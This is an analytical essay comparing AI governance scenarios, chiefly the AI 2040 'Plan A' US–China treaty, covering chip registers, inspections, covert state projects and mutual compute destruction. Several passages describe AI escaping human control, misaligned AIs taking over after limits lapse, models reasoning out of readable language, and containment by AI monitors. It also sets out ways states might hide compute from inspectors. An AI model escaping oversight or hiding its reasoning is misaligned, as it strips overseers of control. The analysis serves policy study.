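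Neither president will stop domestic research, because each fears falling behind. They agree only to ban the public release of more capable models and the open publication of very large ones. Each side can easily check that the other complies, since a public release is hard to hide. But their cooperation also makes development more secret, because it moves the most dangerous work out of public view.

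Both endings start from this deal. In Licensed utopia, researchers learn to detect deception inside AI models and then find a reliable way to align them. The Global AI Security Institute, an international body in London, publishes the findings. The United States, the European Union, China and dozens of other countries then sign a treaty that lets licensed companies develop AI up to a set capability threshold. The companies must use standard alignment techniques and accept audits and on-site inspections. Members vote each year on whether to raise the threshold.

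In Unstable pause, the models stop reasoning in language that people can read, and alignment research falls behind. Academic laboratories and foreign safety institutes cannot study the unreleased models, so they test their ideas on weaker ones that may be incapable of the same deception. Safety experts ask governments to share the new models with a few trusted outside scientists. Washington hesitates because the models may reveal military capabilities, and Beijing has similar concerns. In July 2031, FrontierAI's chief executive urges a new American president to reconsider the ban. The president approves a year of government research with the company's strongest system in classified data centres. China does the same within days, and generals on both sides treat the programmes as a race.

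The endings diverge over whether to open unreleased models to outside scrutiny or put them to work in secret. But that decision alone can't account for the different outcomes, because the researchers also have better luck in Licensed utopia. They solve alignment before governments sign the treaty, which makes an agreement much easier. If the White House had opened its models in Unstable pause, the outside scientists might still have failed.

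The Arms race scenario tests cooperation under worse conditions. In July 2028, China offers a mutual pause on military AI, linked to its actions around Taiwan, and the United States refuses because it cannot verify compliance. In Multipolar world, a Chinese blockade and a nuclear threat follow. The United States then accepts a pause on some military programmes, although neither side can yet verify it with confidence. Third-party auditors arrive at data centres and chip factories only after the truce, so verification matters more for keeping the agreement than for signing it. CFG originally assumed that such a race would lead to acute conflict, but wrote Multipolar world after experts suggested that states might act with more restraint.

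*The closing window for AI governance*, the Centre for Future Generations' commentary on the scenarios, calls the lack of reliable verification a fundamental barrier to cooperation. Satellites can find large data centres but cannot show what the software inside is doing. The commentary also warns that meaningful cooperation may become possible only after a serious incident.

The RAND study seems to support that warning, since its treaty also follows an accident. But both studies assume the accident, so neither tests whether governments could cooperate without one. Agreement between the three projects is also weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. CFG's advisers included Kokotajlo and Lifland of *AI 2027* and Jeff Alstott of RAND, whom Pavel and colleagues thank for supporting their report.

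### Centralisation and secrecy are separate variables

Both grids classify development by how many actors are near the frontier. For the cooperative and covert routes, who can see what those actors are doing matters at least as much. The number of actors doesn't determine this, since a centralised project can admit inspectors and many competitors can work in secret. CFG's stories include such cases.

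In Licensed utopia, only a few developers lead, but they work under audits and on-site inspection. In Arms race, the United States brings its three leading laboratories into a government project that only 200 people know about. Other employees hear what the Centre for Future Generations calls "vague lies". In Take-off, there are strong competitors in both the United States and China, yet FrontierAI keeps its best model to itself and releases an open one that is already five months out of date.

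In the Arms race scenario, secrecy fails as Kokotajlo predicted. China soon discovers the American project, while the US government and the companies publicly deny that it exists. The number of developers doesn't reliably indicate even how well a project can keep its secrets from spies. *Should there be just one western AGI project* notes that a single project might be easier to protect because it has less surface to attack, but lists how much more secure it would be as an open question.

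RAND's grid leaves out secrecy, which makes it hard to explain why some of its scenarios end differently. The New '90s and Mushroom Cloud Computing both have an American lead and restrictions on China's access to chips, but the first ends in American dominance and the second perhaps in war. Pavel and colleagues observe that beliefs about AGI's strategic value could drive a conflict more than its real capabilities do. China's beliefs depend partly on what it can see. If the American project were hidden, China might overestimate it and panic. Inspection could reassure China or confirm that it was about to fall permanently behind. The grid does not distinguish these cases, and a government facing a secretive rival may not know which column it is in.

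CFG's nine factors have a similar gap. CFG counts AI research as automated when AI can speed up the whole process at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses it that way. A company that hides such a system therefore gets the same entry as one that announces it. CFG considered whether companies could protect their models and research from theft, but left this out because it mainly affects other factors, such as China's ability to catch up. It also discarded every future in which the United States and China race without automated AI research, because governments would probably not treat weaker AI as a national security priority. This excludes races that begin because one side wrongly suspects the other of having a breakthrough.

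The entry for a multilateral safety agreement depends on what countries sign, not on whether they comply. If enough countries joined, the treaty in The Corked Bottle would count as a "yes", like the treaty in Licensed utopia.

The newer scenarios from Britain's Government Office for Science improve on both studies by treating global cooperation and the concentration of development as separate uncertainties, so a planner can consider a world with few developers and strong cooperation. But none of their six main questions concerns whether one country could detect another's hidden work.

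Adding a yes-or-no entry for secrecy would help only a little, because the danger from a covert project depends on how fast it can advance and how soon inspectors are likely to find it. If inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden project each year, a project that needs two years to reach AGI has a 64 per cent chance (0.8²) of finishing undetected. If a shortage of chips stretches the work to ten years, that chance falls to about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰). Pavel and colleagues say that the treaty in The Corked Bottle slows both cheats significantly, but they do not estimate how many chips each has hidden, how long the work would take or how likely inspectors are to find it.

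## AI 2040: a US–China agreement worked out year by year

In RAND's *The Corked Bottle*, both signatories cheat. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a treaty between the United States and China that is designed for countries that expect each other to cheat. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action, but the agreement delays it until 2040.

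The group recommends Plan A but does not expect it to happen. Kokotajlo defended the plan and revised parts of it in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in late July, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains it on Astral Codex Ten, though the group has not officially endorsed his account.

### Five options for a new president

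In the scenario, 2027 and 2028 look much like 2026. AI agents improve and disrupt several professions, but they still need people to manage them. AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the new president has to choose among five plans.

| Plan | American policy | Main weakness, according to the AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| D: do nothing | Let companies automate AI research as fast as they can | AIs improve themselves too fast for people to keep control |
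| C: burn the lead | Regulate, but never enough to fall behind China | This buys only a few months |
| B: fight China | Regulate, and sabotage Chinese AI to gain more time | The conflict may escalate |
| A: coordinated slowdown | Agree with China to develop AI slowly and openly | Regulators may approve something dangerous |
| S: shut it all down | Halt AI development indefinitely | The halt probably won't last |

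The group also wrote short scenarios for the other plans. In the ones for Plans B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States refuses to let China verify American compliance. Plan A therefore depends on the United States accepting the same inspections it demands of China.

### From chip factories to superintelligence

The agreement starts with new chips because few companies can make them. Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China design AI chips. A few manufacturers, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel and China's SMIC, produce them. The two governments order these firms to supply only licensed customers, and both send inspectors to check.

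Next, the countries compile a shared record of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors trace the rest through the manufacturers' sales records. The group estimates that this would find 98.5 per cent of the chips. Kokotajlo points out that smuggling could still ruin the deal, because China's government may not know where its smuggled chips are and so couldn't prove that it wasn't hiding them. He would have the US either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

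Each country then moves its chips into licensed data centres that the other can audit. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. 80,000 Hours puts the initial hardware cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, with perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent added to the cost of each new data centre. In the scenario, AI development stops for about six months in 2029 while inspectors set up the system.

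After that, companies must publish their training methods, model designs and alignment techniques under a rule of total research transparency, and a public website shows logs of their research as it happens. Customers' conversations stay private. Model weights also stay private, because anyone who had them could remove the training that makes a model refuse to help terrorists.

Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary audits would probably be enough. He objected that a company could do whatever it liked between an auditor's monthly visits, or pass off dangerous training as harmless safety research. Rival companies have the expertise to notice this and a motive to report it. But he thinks this rule is probably the part of the plan least likely to be adopted.

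One reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post argued that publishing research could spread an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader proposed restricting advanced findings to researchers with security clearances and stationing Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Another reader replied that both governments would then know the algorithm, and each could secretly run it. Keeping research from the public would make misuse by small groups harder, but it would not stop the two governments most capable of running a covert project.

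Training resumes under a ceiling on AI capabilities, which the two countries raise together from the early 2030s. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still build and sell models. Most improvement comes from additional compute, because governments can reverse those gains by destroying chips, while they cannot make people forget a better algorithm. Researchers are allowed to look for better algorithms, but the Consortium, which grows to include most major countries, decides which are too dangerous to use.

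In the mid-2030s, the countries pause again once AI matches the best human experts. The group believes people could contain such AI even if it were misaligned. The data centres have such slow outside connections that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and alert human monitors. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the countries use the pause to have vast numbers of expert-level AIs work on alignment.

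The world still changes extremely quickly. By 2036–37, only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs, and most people live on a dividend from the AI economy. But countries have to limit growth, because small differences in growth rates would soon upset the balance of power. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the ratio of the American economy to China's would grow by a factor of (2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰, or about nine, in a decade. The Consortium therefore confines AI-run industry to monitored zones.

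Around 2040, once researchers are confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Humans still make everyday policy. In the story, the AIs begin building superintelligence soon afterwards, but Alexander says this is for the sake of the narrative and that they could wait until 2100 if they needed to.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

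The danger of a slowdown of this kind is that, if the deal collapsed, the race would be much faster than the one it had prevented, because developers would have far more chips. Kokotajlo suggests that if the leading developers were a year away from superintelligence in 2029, they might need only a month by 2033.

The group proposes letting each country destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal began, a threat it calls mutually assured compute destruction. It describes two ways to arrange this and recommends using both. Each country's chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the other country. The countries could also build their new data centres abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's territory. Kokotajlo says other host countries would work just as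 well.

Each country keeps a reserve of chips that the threat does not cover, so a breakdown would roughly restore the old balance. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson writes that in 2040 the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute and China has 20 per cent, while their reserves are split 80 to 8. If both countries destroyed the chips outside the reserves, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. This gives China a strong reason to keep the deal, but also a strong reason not to carry out its own threat if the United States broke it.

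### Who would want the deal

Alexander expects China to sign mainly because it is losing the AI race. Chinese leaders might share American worries about the speed of AI progress and the loss of human control, but even if they did not, they would prefer an enforced tie to losing.

Kokotajlo is less sure about their present views. He thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control seriously and believe that time is on their side, in which case they would prefer no deal. An alarming accident could change their minds, as could realising that America's advantage in compute will keep it ahead until superintelligence arrives. He suspects that the United States is less likely to want a deal, because its lead makes continuing look safe. He repeats his warning about concentrated power to Americans, and adds that racing could provoke a war with countries that fear what the winner would do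 to them.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a detailed critique, doubts that China will ever feel so far behind. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, while China leads in electricity generation, batteries, industrial robots and much else. A confident country might refuse some of the most invasive inspections in history even if it was about to lose. Kokotajlo concedes that this "significantly undermines" his argument, but replies that the United States would have more reason to sign if China were catching up.

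That reply doesn't solve the problem. A deal needs both countries to want it at the same time, and on this argument one country's interest falls as the other's rises. Fear of losing control of AI is a better basis for a deal than China's weakness because it doesn't depend on who is ahead, but both governments would have to share that fear.

Kokotajlo has since decided that the United States should regulate its own companies before asking China to do the same. He changed his mind partly because of Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve the plan and thinks it overemphasises a race with China. One possible rule would make companies use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 20 per cent for research and training, compared with perhaps half today. Kokotajlo guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. He expects China to gain only a little ground, because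 its companies rely heavily on American ideas. A country that had already slowed its own companies would also be more believable when it proposed a treaty.

### Why the slowdown has to end

If alignment remains unsolved, Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely, but the group doubts it would last that long. Alexander's main evidence comes from arms control. START and its successor, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. By his count, the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

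According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the group's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6.3 per cent annually, and the agreement would have roughly a 20 per cent chance of lasting 25 years in good order and a 4 per cent chance of lasting 50.

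The risk might not stay constant, though, and the precedents are mixed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, although North Korea left it. The treaty also bars most of its members from acquiring weapons they have never had, whereas an AI treaty would restrain the countries in the lead. The START treaties seem closer to Plan A in that respect.

Two technical problems also get worse with time. A country might use the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors missed to develop dangerous AI, though the group calculates that this would take more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms also reduce the hardware needed to develop it. Once a university-sized cluster could train a dangerous model, inspectors would have little hope of finding every such cluster. Outside the scenario's main text, Alexander adds that a longer delay leaves people exposed to pandemics, nuclear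 war and other dangers that AI might help to prevent.

These arguments are the group's main reason for preferring Plan A to Plan S. Kokotajlo says he might switch to Plan S if he became convinced that stable agreements could last for decades, and a reply in the launch discussion says that Plan S "might even be better". He also favours Plan A because a covert project could eventually overtake everyone else under a complete halt, while under Plan A the open projects can speed up to stay ahead.

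Nate Soares of MIRI would prefer a shutdown to Plan A. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his prediction that people working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and press ahead. But Soares doesn't consider attempting Plan A hopeless, because he thinks it might produce evidence that convinces leaders to choose a shutdown.

The group has run about ten role-play exercises that begin with the United States and China informally agreeing to something like Plan A. These went better on average than its other exercises. But in roughly two of them, governments limited compute without requiring research transparency. The limits gained several years, but researchers made little progress on alignment in that time. A new administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over.

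### Settling disputes without destroying the data centres

Plan A specifies in detail how countries can watch and threaten each other, but not how they should settle a disagreement. In the scenario's 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let AI learn new skills while it works. American regulators consider this dangerous because they test models before release. Chinese regulators disagree. The two presidents bargain, make threats and yell at each other, and China agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

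*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks whether the plan amounts to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Treaties normally include procedures that limit the use of raw power, and governments may refuse to make their economies so vulnerable without them. But any tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would tend to displease Beijing.

Kokotajlo replies that the group debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. Even without one, he considers open research and a mutual threat much better than the present situation. Most disagreements would lead to ordinary diplomatic pressure, such as tariffs, because destroying the data centres would be far too drastic a response to a trade dispute.

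The critique's author replied with a stronger argument. Radar can show that a country has launched nuclear missiles, but the evidence that AI is about to escape control might be a disagreement among experts. A government might also use the threat for unrelated reasons. For example, China could gain from destroying both countries' data centres if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's. More transparency would make it clearer what a company was doing, but experts who saw the same logs could still disagree about the danger. A standing panel with agreed tests would help, though neither government would have to trust its verdict.

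### Monitoring and privacy

Monitoring chips may also let inspectors see what people use them for. The critique describes optical taps that would give governments access to the unencrypted text passing through AI data centres. Plan A has rules against keeping customers' data, but they cover little of the world's compute. According to the critique, the strongest guarantee applies to at most 100,000 H100e, while up to 100 million H100e get a probabilistic version and up to 100 billion get none. If all three limits were reached, about one-millionth of the compute would have the full guarantee. The plan also bans new advanced models with public weights, so people could not avoid monitoring by running one themselves.

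*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the rules for chip factories, buyers and data centres mostly require them to register and accept inspections. It compares this with how governments have long regulated ordinary products such as food. The comparison works for the factories, but less well for data centres through which most business, political and personal decisions might pass.

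Kokotajlo argues that surveillance would be worse under plans B, C and D than under Plan A, because fewer companies and countries would have leading AI and the public would know less about it. He also says Plan A would still work without the ban on public weights and with much stronger privacy rules. This is a significant concession because it makes the most intrusive features optional. But governments might keep those features, and the plan has no threat comparable to compute destruction to make them respect privacy.

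### The problem of dry tinder

Davidson compares the growing stock of chips to a city that keeps a fire outside its gates while filling its streets with dry wood. His concern is an intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI research so quickly that capabilities surge. In Plan A, compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, which gives:

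speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ of the growth in compute)

An intelligence explosion that would originally have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and about 14 hours in 2040 (625 times faster). A cheater could also use published algorithms that the Consortium had banned. As more countries and companies caught up, more of them could try to cheat.

Mutual destruction would have to work very quickly to prevent this, because a delay of several days might give the cheating country time to copy its new AI elsewhere or send troops to defend its data centres. A third major power would complicate this. If Europe placed some data centres within China's reach and others within America's, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy part of Europe's compute.

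Davidson worries most that governments would not carry out the threat to punish a cheat. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation discourages a country from attacking. Under Plan A, the same fear could discourage a country from punishing a cheat, since it would lose its own data centres in return. The punishing country might also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the cheat from rebuilding quickly, which by the late 2030s would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

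Kokotajlo accepts that other governments might let the United States proceed rather than ruin their own economies. He imagines an American president who believes that researchers have solved alignment, and other countries that think the president is probably right. He argues that they would let the United States proceed only if the danger looked tolerable, and that several years of public safety research would still have improved the odds.

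This answers the case he describes better than the one Davidson fears, in which the evidence is ambiguous and the economic loss is certain. A government could then hesitate even if it thought the danger was serious. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres of a country that broke the treaty, without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could wreck much of the world's economy.

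How much the problem matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. For someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it faster adds little risk. But compute shortages might otherwise have prevented an explosion, in which case Plan A could create a new danger.

Davidson's alternative is to stop building chips and data centres and let software improve slowly. Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative plan" but prefers his own for several reasons. New kinds of algorithm seem more likely to defeat existing safety methods than larger versions of familiar models. Plentiful compute would also let developers use safer but less efficient methods. For example, if AI that reasons in readable language needed ten times as much compute, developers could still use it in a world with many more chips.

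Davidson leans towards starting with software because governments could still build more chips later. If they started with chips and changed their minds, they would have to destroy extremely valuable property. This is a good argument, though Davidson acknowledges that software advances can leak to covert projects.

### The odds of anything like Plan A

80,000 Hours reports that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance. Friedman reports that individual authors' estimates range from 3 to 15 per cent. The legal publication Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo has changed his estimate since publication, which may explain the difference.

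Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if the plan is adopted. Combined with the 48 per cent chance of serious trouble within ten years, this implies that fewer than a third of such breakdowns would end in catastrophe. Anyone persuaded by Davidson's argument may find that too hopeful.

Friedman mainly objects that the scenario assumes the political change its whole policy depends on. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement adds that the scenario overlooks a likely alternative, in which a government alarmed by superintelligence takes over the AI companies. Kokotajlo answers that political limits can shift very quickly. In some of the roughly 100 exercises the group has run, the United States and China agreed to shut down AI development, but usually only after a superintelligent AI had escaped human control.

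## A hidden Chinese project tested against that agreement

In one branch of *AI 2040*, China signs Plan A and has a place in the open programme, but also runs a covert project on chips it has kept off the register, hoping that project will reach superintelligence first. This is the most direct comparison of the two routes in the literature, because the same government takes both. To win, the covert project has to stay hidden and progress fast enough. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at less than 10 per cent and concludes that the attempt would not be worth making.

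AI Futures Project is less certain than that conclusion suggests. In *Plan A*, a follow-up post about remaining research, it calls its model of covert projects a current best guess and says that many team members had different intuitions about it. The result depends mainly on how few chips the covert project would have.

### How much compute China could keep back

The group's main estimate, as quoted by a reader of the follow-up post, is that China could secretly hold between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute when the deal begins (an 80 per cent interval). This assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal and does it competently, that the United States carries out its own side of Plan A competently, and that American officials get no unambiguous evidence of a breach, though they may strongly suspect one. The share could be larger if China prepared for longer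 or the United States enforced the rules badly.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million. In the branch, the covert project has about 500,000, or 0.25 per cent of the total. The same reader reports a median of 1.5 million, or 0.75 per cent, and according to a reply, that figure does not yet account for detection.

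These numbers are consistent with Astral Codex Ten's figure of 98.5 per cent for the share of chips that inspectors could trace. The remaining 1.5 per cent would be 3 million H100e, slightly above the top of the interval, and Alexander treats it as a worst case in which China has cheated as much as it can. The branch is a milder test, since its project has a third of the median amount and a sixth of the worst case. Testing whether Plan A would survive determined cheating requires considering the larger figures too.

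### How long the work would take

About half of the world's compute in the scenario, or 100 million H100e, goes to AI research and development. That is 200 times the covert project's stock. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times less compute would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same factor applied to every further tenfold cut, the rule would be:

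slowdown = 6^(log₁₀ of research compute ÷ hidden compute)

For a ratio of 200, the logarithm is about 2.3 and the slowdown is about 60 times. Replacing the 6 with 3.5 or 8 changes the slowdown to 18 or 120 times. The slowdown also varies greatly with the amount of hidden compute.

| Hidden compute (H100e) | Share of 200 million | Research compute ÷ hidden compute | Slowdown (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
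| 200,000 (bottom of the interval) | 0.1% | 500 | 130 times (30–270) |
| 500,000 (the branch) | 0.25% | 200 | 60 times (18–120) |
| 1.5 million (quoted median) | 0.75% | 67 | 26 times (10–44) |
| 2.8 million (top of the interval) | 1.4% | 36 | 16 times (7–25) |

This extrapolates from an estimate for a single tenfold cut, and it could be wrong in either direction. With very few chips, researchers might be unable to run some necessary experiments, or they might respond to the scarcity by finding methods that need less compute. The group's related estimate for extra compute, a fivefold speed-up for each tenfold increase, would give a slowdown of about 40 times for the branch.

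If the leading developers were one year from superintelligence when the pause began, the covert project in the branch would need about 60 years to do the same work under this rule. In the scenario, it finishes much sooner. One reader worked out from the branch that the project would match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044, some 14 years after the pause. The reader asked why a year of work would take so long, and a co-author of the scenario replied that the project has far less compute than a normal one. But if the extrapolation is even roughly right, it is harder to explain why the project would finish so soon.

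Leaked algorithms probably explain much of the difference. The rule leaves out anything the covert project learns from outside, but under Plan A the project could read everyone else's research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. If that rate continued and every improvement reached the covert project, then after just under five years its 500,000 H100e could do what 100 million did in 2029. If the agreement held the rate to 1.5 times a year, this would take about 13 years.

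Better chips could shorten the work further, but only if the project could get them, and the agreement sends new chips to licensed data centres. The same report estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. The main effect is that each new chip the inspectors lose track of is more useful to the project than one they lost earlier.

The ratio of 200 may also be too high, because it compares the covert project with all research worldwide, and companies in a race keep secrets from one another and duplicate a lot of work. If the leading company had a quarter of the world's research compute, the relevant ratio would be 50 and the slowdown about 21 times.

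The larger hidden stocks of compute are more worrying. With 2.8 million H100e, the rule implies that one year's work would take about 16 years, before counting any leaks. The group's estimate of more than a decade for a project of about this size is plausible only if the agreement keeps most algorithmic progress from reaching the hidden project. Since Plan A does not hand over to aligned AIs until around 2040, a hidden project with that much compute would not need much luck to finish before then.

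The project would also have to avoid discovery throughout. A 15 per cent chance of detection each year would leave about a 10 per cent chance of staying hidden for 14 years, before considering whether the project was fast enough. In the story, countries are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, partly because they have lie detectors and ways for AI to audit data without revealing it. The AI Futures Project calls these "AI Silver Bullet" technologies and wants people to speed up their development. If these technologies never worked, the estimate of less than 10 per cent would depend more on ordinary methods of finding chips and buildings.

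### What ownership records reveal

Public records today fall well short of the 98.5 per cent that the group hopes inspectors could reach. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well inspectors could enforce an agreement as the compute needed to break it falls. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or about 78 per cent, to the company that owned them. Another 1.1 million were in China without a named owner, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners the researchers could not identify.

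Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That is about 5 per cent of the total, more than three times the share in Alexander's worst case. It is also a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster built from existing chips. The two percentages do not contradict each other, because governments would have tools that Epoch AI lacked, such as compulsory declarations, customs files and intelligence services. But the group's figure is a forecast of what a well-run search would achieve, and nobody has yet tried one.

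Inspectors who know who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites that outsiders can verify, had located about 15 per cent of the chips. Inspectors would have to ask the owners to show them the rest.

The chips that companies will soon make matter more than those already in use. If the world total reaches 200 million H100e in 2029, a million chips lost today, at roughly one H100e each, would be about 0.5 per cent of it, which is within the group's interval. About nine-tenths of the compute that Plan A's inspectors would have to find does not exist yet, so governments could still keep good records of it from the start.

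The supply chain helps inspectors track new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. They consider a secret factory for leading AI chips infeasible at present. Once inspectors can follow every new chip from the factory to a licensed data centre, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

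However, companies have already sold many chips under much weaker rules. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group in Washington that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that traders had diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy only around 430 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues give (about $500,000 for 16). Investigators can therefore find fairly small transactions in trade records, but they cannot tell from those records how many others they missed. C4ADS also describes a company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware into Southeast Asia, and whose complicated ownership may lead back to China.

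Some chips may have reached Chinese companies without any smuggling. In June, the think tank FDD (2026) reported on a loophole in American export controls involving Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Nobody knows how many chips these subsidiaries bought. New guidance from the US Commerce Department let firms keep using hardware they had bought without a licence, and did not require chip makers to check whether future orders would end up with such subsidiaries. Inspectors who visited only sites in China would never see these chips, so a register would have to cover third countries from the start.

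### How inspectors could find undeclared sites

Satellites are the most useful tool a country can use without its rival's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts (MW), enough for roughly 10,000 H100e, mainly by their cooling equipment. This conclusion relies on a single public study, in which a computer program identified every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every smaller one. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the study did not test sites that a government was trying to hide. If a government did try to hide its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors could not completely rule out ones with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100e, though they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

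Power consumption provides a second check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, similar to 5,500 American homes, which implies about 120 MW for 100,000. Other estimates for 100,000 H100s range from about 100 to 150 MW, depending mostly on how much supporting equipment they include. At these rates, the branch's 500,000 H100e would need between 500 and 750 MW, a very large amount to leave unexplained. But the same paper estimates that performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year, so after four years, new chips could provide the same compute with less than a sixth of the power. Inspectors would also need electricity companies to share their records, so the agreement has to guarantee access to them.

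*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests ways to combine these methods. Data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' documents can reveal a site that does not appear in the chip records. Infrared and aerial images can help inspectors choose which buildings to visit. Inspectors could also check that a licensed data centre has no hidden rooms, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency compares nuclear facilities with their declared designs.

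Physical inspection becomes easier if the rules cover possession as well as use. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would prohibit keeping more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility. An inspector who found a larger cluster outside one would not have to prove what it was used for, because keeping it there would itself be a breach.

Informants could expose sites that no instrument detects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and notes that they have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claim. A large covert project needs builders, technicians, suppliers and AI researchers, any of whom might talk. Small sites employ fewer people, but a project with many of them would have more places to protect. If each of 50 sites had an independent 95 per cent chance of staying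 secret, the chance that all of them did would be about 8 per cent. In practice the risks would be linked, since one informant might know about several sites.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could secretly train AI in a seabed data centre with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. Supplying power and cooling looks feasible, but maintenance would be very difficult because many repairs require someone to handle the equipment. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one roughly every half hour.

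Such a site would be easiest to detect during construction and maintenance. About 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the necessary power cables. Most carry transponders, and radar satellites can flag those that switch them off. Monitors can also watch the few shipyards able to build the pressure vessels. Once a site is running, underwater microphones might pick up its electrical hum, but they would usually have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres, often inside the country's territorial waters. Teague and colleagues suggest that an agreement could provide for joint sensors or surveys, and that refusing them would itself raise suspicion. They think a country is unlikely to cheat by building on the seabed.

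None of this research settles what would happen after a discovery. Koopmanschap and Barten analyse only detection. Friedman objects that Plan A still requires trust, because the parties must rely on the original declarations, inspectors and shared standards of evidence. This matters because the group's interval allows for ambiguous evidence. American officials might know of a missing shipment, a suspicious building and a nervous witness, and still be unable to convince China or their own allies. A right to inspect suspicious sites at short notice would resolve many such cases if China honoured it.

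### Whether cheating could pay even if the project lost

Even if the covert project would win less than 10 per cent of the time, as the authors estimate, China might still run it if the prize was large enough and failure did it little harm. One reader on the AI Futures Project's blog adds that slowing America could be a goal in itself. On this view, China gains from signing Plan A while running a covert project, whatever happens to the project, so cheating is much more likely than the authors suppose.

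The argument confuses the decision to sign with the decision to cheat. China would gain from a slower United States as soon as both countries signed, whether or not it cheated, so that gain is only a reason to sign. To justify the covert project, China would need to expect some further benefit from it. If *q* is the chance that the project wins, *V* the value of winning, *d* the chance of being caught and *L* the resulting loss, cheating is better than complying only when *qV* is greater than *dL*. With a 10 per cent chance of winning and a 90 per cent chance of being caught, winning would have to be worth more than nine times the loss.

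The reader's point is stronger when applied to the loss. If inspectors found the project in its tenth year, China would already have had ten years of slower American progress, and no penalty could undo that. The United States might also hesitate to end an agreement that was otherwise working. *L* could then be quite small. Early detection is therefore valuable because it gives the project less time to succeed and lets the United States threaten China with the loss of benefits it has not yet received.

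China could also want a covert project as insurance. If the agreement collapsed, the two sides might destroy each other's data centres, but hidden chips would be safe. A government could build such a reserve without expecting to reach superintelligence first, or even intending to try until the agreement failed. The United States could have the same motive, since it would also have doubts about how long the deal would last. The authors' figure measures the chance of winning a race under the agreement, so it is little help in judging this motive.

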